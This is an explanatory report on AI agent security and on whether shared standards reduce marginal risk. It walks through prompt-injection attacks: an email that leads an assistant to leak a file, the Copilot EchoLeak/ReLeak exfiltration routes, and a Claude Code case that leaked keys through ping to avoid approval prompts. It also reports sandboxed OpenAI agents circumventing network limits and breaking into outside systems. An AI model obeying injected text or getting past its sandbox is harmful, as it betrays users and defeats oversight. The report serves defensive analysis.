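# Shared security standards for AI agents: do they reduce marginal risk?

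## What is an AI agent, how is it attacked, and what counts as a security standard?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, usually over several steps. People use agents to write code, browse the web and handle correspondence. Because an agent acts on text it reads, an outsider who can get text to it can sometimes make it act against its user's interests. Researchers in security, machine learning and programming languages, along with governments and industry groups, have proposed common standards for building and testing agents, hoping to make such attacks rarer or less damaging. Whether the standards do so is a question about marginal risk, the difference in expected harm between a situation and a stated baseline.

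The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a similar description. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focuses on agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside the system itself, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

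### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does this by running the tool requests in the model's output and feeding back the results. The harness also assembles the model's input and can enforce limits, for example by refusing a request or waiting for a person to approve it.

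Tools are the functions that the harness can run. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Many agents also have a memory, which stores facts and past actions that can be added back to the model's input in later tasks. The environment is whatever the tools can reach, such as inboxes, file stores and websites.

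These parts work in a loop. The model receives the task and the observations so far, picks a next step and requests a tool. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input, and this continues until the task ends. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly based on what it has just read, whereas a conventional program mostly follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. One bad input can therefore affect many of an agent's later steps. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile text alters the model's reasoning, the resulting decision changes memory or an outside system, and the agent later observes that changed state and acts on it.

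### How a hostile email could leak a file

An AI office assistant, for example, might read an employee's incoming email, search the company's files and send replies. The employee asks it to go through the morning's messages and answer the routine ones. The harness sends this request to the model along with the developer's standing instructions. The model requests the new messages, and the harness fetches them and adds their text to the same input.

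One message, from a stranger, discusses an invoice but includes a passage, worded as office procedure, stating that replies on this account must include the current price agreement. The model treats the passage as part of its task. It requests a file search, receives the agreement, and requests a reply with the file attached. The harness runs both requests because the employee's account has permission to search files and send mail. A confidential file has now left the company, although no program crashed and nobody stole a password. If the assistant has a memory, the false procedure may remain there and affect later replies.

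This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions into the user's own input. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model designer's rules.

Researchers have demonstrated the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw through which a single email could make Copilot gather internal data and send it to an outside server, without the victim clicking anything. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. There was no evidence that criminals had used it. In December 2026 the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws with the same effect and named them ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's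 *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft had patched all three and Cato knew of no affected customers.

EchoLeak leaked data through a web address that the user's software fetched automatically to display an image. The attack did not require Copilot to have permission to send email, so a harness that restricted only email sending would not have stopped it.

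Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, attributes the flaw to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to get data out. The office assistant has all three. Removing any one would stop the leak, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests ways to do so, such as processing mail only from trusted senders or allowing replies only to approved recipients. These measures apply least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its present task needs. They also make the assistant less useful, since one that processes mail only from trusted senders can't read a new customer's email. Meanwhile, people have been giving agents more access. A survey cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (October 2026) found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email.

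### Why this is not an ordinary bug

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's data, so the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent fix because instructions and data reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can make attacks harder by marking some text as untrusted or training the model to give it less weight, but neither method creates a boundary between instructions and data like the one in a parameterised query.

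David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing privileges the outsider lacks. On this view, designers should assume that some injections will succeed and focus on limiting what a confused model can do.

The Copilot cases fit that advice. Microsoft's fixes after EchoLeak blocked particular routes for getting data out, and about eighteen months later the same team published new ones. Filters that look for suspicious wording have a related weakness, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that in the ReLeak tests, Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed a version presented as a routine business requirement.

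Agents also behave probabilistically, so the same malicious email can fail once and succeed the next time. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure. Testers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal.

This figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, at least one of *n* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 4.7% chance would grow to about 38% over ten attempts and 99% over a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The shortfall from 99% suggests that attempts are not independent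 and that some attacks keep failing however often they are repeated. Even so, an attacker who can send a hundred emails is much more likely to succeed than one who can send only one.

How often attacks succeed depends just as much on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (July 2026) reported a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a general test. In a browser test, the rate was 3.7% without added protection and zero across 129 scenarios with it. That protection scanned incoming text and blocked dangerous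 actions, so the zero reflects both the model and its surrounding software.

An average success rate can also hide differences in harm that matter to a company deciding what to deploy. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes five attacks with an average success rate of 57%. One made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another made it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand.

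### Describing the attacker

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and what they can see and control. Reddy and Gujral give one for EchoLeak. The attacker wants internal information and can send email to the organisation, but cannot query Copilot or use any inside account. The victim asks Copilot for help at least occasionally, and Copilot can read whatever the victim can read. Reddy and Gujral also list the defences in place, including a filter for injected prompts. The same threat model fits the office assistant.

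Kim and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the agent. An external adversary can only plant material that the agent may retrieve, a user-level adversary can write into the agent's input, and an internal adversary can reach components such as the model or its memory. A defence that works against an outsider's emails may not protect against corrupted memory.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat, and it often gives a very different result from a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers deliberately used large computing budgets, so the result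 shows that the defences can be beaten but is weaker evidence of how little computing that takes. CAISI saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. Against an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest newly designed one 81%.

Red teaming aims to find such attacks before criminals do. People, or increasingly AI systems, attack a system to expose its weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, though some models failed far more often than others.

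CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum both use "agent security" to mean protecting agents and what people entrust to them. This excludes criminals using their own agents to break into other systems. Criminals' use of AI still matters where it changes the kind of attacker an office assistant will face. Cato found ReLeak by having AI agents write and test malicious prompts, and criminals could use the same method. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. In October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the security firm Barracuda described real phishing emails that contained a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's assistant, but did not say how widespread they were.

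### Six kinds of shared standard

A shared standard is any common document, protocol, test or certificate meant for use by many organisations. People often call the looser ones frameworks. The word covers things that work in very different ways:

| Kind | Example | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat catalogue | The Top 10 lists from OWASP, a software-security non-profit | Designers' ignorance of known attacks | The attacks themselves |
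| Management process | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Risks that nobody owns, checks or records | A model's confusion of data with instructions |
| Communication protocol | Model Context Protocol (MCP), for connecting agents to tools and data | Incompatible connections and permission controls | Careless implementation, or hostile text in a valid message |
| Reference architecture | CaMeL, a design that tracks where data came from | Whole classes of forbidden action | Attacks outside the design's assumptions |
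| Common test | AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks | Claims that nobody can compare | The weaknesses it finds, or attacks it omits |
| Certificate | Certification to ISO/IEC 27001, on information-security management | A buyer's lack of evidence about a supplier | Anything outside the certified requirements |

A catalogue can alert the office assistant's designer to hostile email, but a listed threat may not have been studied well. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and released materials. Those 22 mostly covered attacks on prompts, memory and tools in single agents, with much less on long-running attacks or complex groups of agents. Management processes have a different gap because many predate agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that respondents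 to CAISI's request widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

Protocols and architectures act on the software directly. MCP gives developers a common way to connect tools and control which ones an agent may use, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that the security of those controls depends on how carefully developers implement them. CaMeL goes further by turning the user's request into code in a restricted language. A separate program runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules on where it may go. In the office assistant, a rule could stop the agent from sending a company file to an unknown address, regardless of how the email affected the model's output. Someone still has to write that rule, and it has to allow legitimate requests, such as a new customer asking for a price list.

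Tests and certificates lower risk only if someone uses what they reveal about an agent to fix a weakness or choose a safer product. A certificate is also only as reliable as the test behind it. If a certificate for the older Claude agent had relied only on the existing attacks, it would have reported an 11% attack success rate, even though new attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

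## What does "marginal risk" mean for an agent, and for a standard?

An attack success rate is only one part of a risk estimate. A firm whose assistant obeys 5% of hostile emails may lose a lot or very little, depending on how many such emails arrive, how much damage each success does and how well the firm coped before it had an assistant. Marginal risk accounts for all of these because it compares expected losses, where an expected loss is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. AI researchers took up the idea in a debate about open models, and it needs some adjustment to fit agents or the standards for them.

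### From open models to agents

In early 2024, policymakers in the United States and Europe were debating what to do about open foundation models, general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Critics worried that criminals would use them for scams, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that nobody could recall a model after its release. In a policy brief described in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and other researchers argued that people should judge these dangers relative to those of closed models or existing technology.

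Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a method. They define marginal risk as the additional risk that society faces because of open models, compared with closed models, older technologies or some other reference point. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet, so a study that tests only the model can't tell how much danger the model adds. The method builds on threat modelling in computer security and has six steps:

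1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add after allowing for the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, with new defences or changes to old ones.
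6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. They then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of specific people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to create and the available defences were poor. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For this second case, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

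All of this concerns people who deliberately misuse a model, but an office assistant can leak a file even when its user means no harm. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) extended marginal risk to cover both cases. They separate existing attacks that AI amplifies, such as phishing, from new risks in "hybrid systems", which combine AI models with ordinary software and include agents.

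For the amplified attacks, Guo and colleagues follow an intrusion through seven steps, from scouting the target to achieving the final goal. They grade the evidence at each step on a four-level scale, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. When they wrote, most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research, while criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people.

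In a hybrid system, an attacker can reach the model through the software around it, as in indirect prompt injection, or reach the software through the model. For instance, if an agent answers questions about a database by writing and running code, an attacker may prompt it to write code that opens restricted records.

Attackers can also combine the two routes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two conventional security flaws and at first thought them useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. A team that checked only the software would have dismissed them, but CAISI's testers combined them with an agent hijacking attack, and the full sequence worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that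 session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

The choice of baseline depends on whether the risk is an amplified attack or a hybrid-system risk. Phishing existed before AI, so an analyst can compare its success before and after. Hijacking an AI office assistant was impossible before firms used them, so the earlier rate of that attack is zero, which isn't a useful baseline. It makes more sense to compare how the same job went when a clerk or an older program handled hostile emails.

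### Two quantities

A claim that agents are risky and a claim that a standard reduces their risk rest on different comparisons:

*Marginal risk of an agent* = E[loss with the agent] − E[loss under the baseline]

*Marginal effect of a standard* = E[loss with the standard] − E[loss under the practice that would otherwise prevail]

E stands for expected value, and a positive result means more harm while a negative one means less. The marginal risks of an agent and of a standard can have opposite signs, because a standard may make agents much safer than they would have been but still riskier than the people they replaced.

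Without a shared standard, firms would seldom have no security at all. Some would restrict an agent's permissions anyway, because their customers or their own engineers insist on it. A standard that only writes down what those firms already do has no marginal effect on them, however sensible its contents. Other firms may copy parts of a standard without formally adopting it, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would understate the standard's effect.

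Anyone who says that a standard lowers marginal risk therefore needs a named threat, a baseline, evidence that the agent adds harm, and evidence that the standard's controls reduce that harm. For the office assistant, the threat might be an outsider who can only send email, as in EchoLeak. The baseline for the standard might be the firm's current assistant with its current permissions. To show that the assistant adds harm, the firm would need some record of how often the clerk fell for similar messages. To show that a control works, testers could run adaptive attacks on the same assistant with and without a rule against sending files to unknown addresses.

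Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, on how easily defenders can respond, comes closest to this last requirement. They treat it as one consideration among several, but it is the main question for a standard, because a standard may describe a real threat correctly and still do nothing to reduce it.

### The office assistant in numbers

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a firm receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and loses $2,000 each time one succeeds. Its expected yearly loss is the number of hostile emails times the success rate times $2,000.

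| Arrangement | Hostile emails | Success rate | Successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | $10,000 |
| Agent, usual practice | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $100,000 |
| Agent under the standard | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $20,000 |
| The same, after attackers adapt | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | $80,000 |
| The same, with wider use of the agent | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | $120,000 |

Relative to the clerk, the agent's marginal risk is $90,000 a year under usual practice and $10,000 under the standard, so the standard's marginal effect is −$80,000 a year. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the standard removes 80% of the loss, even though the firm would still lose twice as much as it did with a clerk.

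The $80,000 saving applies only to a firm that complies. If 40% of firms comply and the rest carry on as before, the average saving across all firms is 0.4 × $80,000, or $32,000. If attackers then learn how the controls work and succeed 4% of the time against complying firms, each of those firms saves only $20,000 and the average saving falls to $8,000, even though neither the standard's text nor the number of complying firms has changed.

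A complying firm may also trust its assistant with more work. If that exposes it to 1,500 hostile emails a year and attackers still succeed 4% of the time, it loses $120,000, more than the $100,000 it would have lost without the standard. The increase in hostile email that would cancel the standard's benefit depends on how effective the controls remain. At a 4% success rate, a 25% increase is enough, while at 1% the volume would have to reach five times its original level before losses returned to $100,000.

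If clerks used to handle the extra 500 hostile emails, those messages were already costing the firm $5,000 a year, so the $120,000 should be compared with $105,000. The standard still does worse, but by a smaller margin.

The formulas also leave out benefits. If the assistant saves more than $90,000 a year in staff time, the firm could reasonably accept the added losses. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own method doesn't weigh benefits against risks either, so it can't settle whether to release a model. Expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. Fifty thefts of $2,000 have the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing $10 million, but a small firm would probably survive the thefts.

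### Which baseline?

The choice of baseline can change the answer more than the standard does. Suppose, instead of a clerk, the firm had previously used a program that sent fixed replies. No email could make such a program attach a price agreement, so the assistant's marginal risk would be the full $100,000. But the program could answer only some of the messages the assistant handles, so it is a fair baseline only for those messages.

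Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, recommend comparing an AI system with the process it would replace. They focus on cases where nobody has reliable records of correct outcomes, because the outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or can't be known. People may also have treated the old process as safe mainly out of habit. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the difference between the two systems without establishing the absolute risk of each. Their approach would suit the office assistant. The clerk's 0.5% is probably the hardest figure in the table to obtain, because few firms would know how many hostile emails a clerk had obeyed.

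Developers of large models must also choose a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A model may add a lot of risk compared with the technology of 2023 but little compared with last month's models. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, so two companies that both report a "small" marginal risk can mean quite different things.

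Some developers go further and compare themselves with competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed the published safety frameworks of AI companies as of October 2025. At least six of thirteen organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

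OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had a similar clause, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small, and said it would then press the US government to regulate.

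Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. A company would have to assess a competitor's model and its safeguards from outside, even though companies have trouble assessing their own. Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

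The argument is weaker still for hijacked agents. A terrorist seeking help with a weapon might switch to whichever model refuses least, so one company's safeguards can lose much of their value when another company has none. But a hijacked office assistant harms the firm that uses it, and that firm is no better off because a worse assistant exists, unless it would otherwise have bought that one. Williams and colleagues make a related point that when a second company weakens its protections against accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice, more users face the danger and total harm increases.

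### Small margins and large totals

Despite these difficulties, there is a good case for marginal reasoning. It prevents people from blaming an agent for losses that would have happened anyway, such as the clerk's $10,000. It also helps a firm work out what a control is worth. A control that costs $50,000 a year is worth buying if it prevents $80,000 of annual losses, but not if it prevents only $8,000. Differences in risk are often easier to measure than total risk, particularly for catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability reliably. European transport regulation has a comparable principle, known by its French initials as GAMAB, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

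The main practical worry is that total risk can climb without anyone noticing. If each new model is 5% riskier than the last, and each developer compares only against the previous model, every release looks acceptable, but after ten releases the risk has increased by 63%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum about "risk creep". Safety could also decline suddenly. When companies use competitors as their baseline, the least careful company sets the level for everyone, and one company cutting its protections can prompt the others to cut theirs.

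The moral objection is that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. They also describe a worker who develops a fatal cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

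Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that measuring marginal risk doesn't authorize anyone to do anything. That reply works for Kapoor and colleagues, who say their method is not a complete basis for release decisions. It works less well for a company policy that uses the measurement to decide whether safeguards can be weaker. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer partly addresses this problem, but a company could keep that promise and still weaken its safeguards almost as far as a careless competitor does.

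The creep problem is easier to fix. An organisation can keep one baseline fixed at a set date and publish the total risk alongside the difference. For the office assistant, it would report both the $80,000 that the standard saves and the $20,000 that the firm still loses.

The competitor argument also supports shared standards. Google DeepMind's framework notes that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. In those cases, a company acting alone gets little for its money and has a reason to stop, while a standard that binds all the companies could reduce risk by more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. This applies mostly to misuse, because attackers can switch to a less protected system. A firm that secures its own office assistant gets most of the benefit even if no other firm does the same.

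### The Binance theft

Real incidents rarely have a baseline for comparison. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that included hijacking one of its internal AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the claim.

Binance's initial report, as described in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), traces the attack to June. An engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his role and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On October 20 they used that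 computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own container and run the script that emptied the wallets.

Early accounts of AI's role were wrong, or at least incomplete. The day after the theft, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign of AI use. According to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*, Binance had at first pointed to a single engineer's laptop, and then said that it had found "additional points of breach". Four days later, The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported that Binance had listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers'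 techniques. An AI incident database that closed its entry on October 30 would have recorded the largest cryptocurrency theft ever as unrelated to AI.

It is still hard to say how much of the loss to attribute to the tool. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that using the victim's own AI was the only novelty, and that no other step needed a model. The tool's marginal contribution depends on whether the attackers would have reached the two engineers' machines some other way. If *q* is the probability that the theft would have succeeded without the tool, that contribution is (1 − *q*) × $6.3 billion. A *q* of 0.9 gives $630 million and a *q* of 0.5 gives $3.15 billion, and nobody outside the investigation has much basis for choosing between them. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since Binance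 says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

Supporters of a standard would have a similar problem if they claimed it could have prevented the theft. Tighter limits on the AI tool might have stopped it, as might a narrower deployment permission or a rule that employees run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine. Segal says the virtual machine rule would have removed the entire attack. If each measure would have been enough on its own, supporters of each could claim credit for preventing the whole $6.3 billion loss, and their claims would add up to three times the actual loss. In the asbestos case, by contrast, the contributions add up to zero. Two of the three measures are also ordinary computer security that has little to do with agents.

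Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao has since called for an industry alliance whose members would share best practices and audit one another's security (The Block, *CZ calls for crypto security alliance as AI-driven attacks accelerate*, 2026). Such an alliance would produce shared standards. To measure its effect, researchers would have to account for what exchanges would do anyway after a theft of this size. Binance has already rebuilt the affected wallet system and changed the access controls on its internal AI tools without an alliance.

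### A moving baseline

Attackers' abilities also change, sometimes faster than anyone can complete a study. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how well three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The results are relevant to the office assistant only as evidence of how skilled its attackers will be.

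AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier AISI tests, this one had no deliberately planted way in. The models had to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research section of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

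In these results, a model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra is faster than GPT-6 Astra and costs $261 less per break-in, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol could not break in at all. A company that compared each model only with the one before it would report a large marginal risk for GPT-6 Astra and a modest one for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous. Neither comparison gives the marginal risk relative to skilled human attackers, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help such an attacker.

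Models' cyber abilities improved faster than AISI expected. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that a model had first completed an expert-level cyber task that year, and that models succeeded on about half of apprentice-level tasks. In April 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

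The test differed from a real attack in several ways, most of which helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had disabled one Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them. The results are a floor for what the models can do under these conditions, and only weak evidence of how often they would succeed against a network with active defenders.

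The NCSC nevertheless advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An old estimate of a standard's effect can be too low or too high. In the office assistant example, suppose better attackers double both success rates, to 10% under usual practice and 2% under the standard. The standard then saves $160,000 a year instead of $80,000, although the complying firm's own loss doubles to $40,000. But if better attackers can get around the controls and succeed 9% of the time despite the standard, it saves only $20,000 and the complying firm loses $180,000. The firm could not tell from a study done the previous year which of these had happened. For this reason, Guo and colleagues recommend repeating marginal-risk assessments continuously, with benchmarks that also include attacks and defences that do not use AI.

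Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the standards and frameworks needed to protect the UK already exist, and that the urgency of applying them is new. His advice, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, includes removing unnecessary internet access, fixing vulnerabilities within hours and monitoring continuously. Zero Energy can't confirm or refute his claim, because the network had strong preventive controls but no team to detect and respond to an attack. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and to start models both outside and inside it. Comparing results from the two starting points would directly measure how much protection the outer defences add.

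## Why do security, machine-learning and programming-language researchers each want standards?

Researchers in all three fields agree that a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, and that attackers can exploit this. They disagree about where to put the defence, so they want to standardise different things. Security researchers want to put the defence in the software around the model and standardise an architecture. Machine-learning researchers want to put it in the model's training and standardise a test. Programming-language researchers want to put it in the language an agent uses to write its plans and standardise a way of writing rules that a computer can check.

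The three fields differ mainly in approach, and some researchers work across them. Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr helped create both AgentDojo, a common test for agents, and CaMeL, the best-known language-based design. Tramèr also worked on the adaptive attacks that beat most of 12 published defences.

### Security: assume the model will be fooled

Security researchers have decades of experience in building dependable systems from parts they don't trust. An operating system gives each program limited access and checks its requests, whether or not anyone suspects the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and elsewhere, applies this approach to agents. The model may request any action, but a separate program, the reference monitor, compares each request with a written policy and refuses whatever the policy forbids.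 The monitor works the same way whether the model has been hijacked, is mistaken or has harmful aims of its own.

Several older principles support this design, including least privilege and complete mediation, which requires every request to go through the monitor. Rules on information flow cover what happens after a permitted read, so an assistant that may open a price agreement still can't pass it to a stranger later. Designers must also protect the monitor from tampering and allow for people who approve requests without understanding them.

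*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real agents, all of which violated the information-flow principle and at least one other principle. In one case, a hidden instruction in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read secret keys from a settings file. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. The agent put the keys into the address it pinged, and the routine lookup of that address delivered them to the attacker.

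Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found more basic faults in four widely used open-source agents. They tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, and three similar programs, one of which makes security a main design goal. All four fed trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. They also enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so whatever the limits are supposed to stop could tamper with them. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of these faults, though some features of such agents remain insecure by design.

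A standard based on this diagnosis would specify the boundary and leave the choice of model open. An auditor can read an explicit policy, engineers can check it against a specification, and tightening it doesn't reintroduce a vulnerability that an earlier version fixed.

But capable models may find ways around the boundary. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) misused a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and get around network restrictions. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

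*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to poor implementation, because the package service could make internet requests that the network rules blocked the agents from making. That explanation fits, but it would fit any breach, since every breach shows that some route went unchecked. The incident is also evidence that a well-funded team can get the boundary wrong.

### Machine learning: make the model harder to fool

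The case for working on the model starts with the fact that models can interpret meaning far better than fixed rules can. Agents often ought to follow instructions that they find in data. If a customer's email asks the office assistant to quote an order number in its reply, the assistant should do so, even though the instruction comes from an outsider. A rule against obeying outsiders would make the assistant nearly useless. A rule that allows this request has to distinguish it from a request for the confidential price agreement, and the difference lies in what the words mean.

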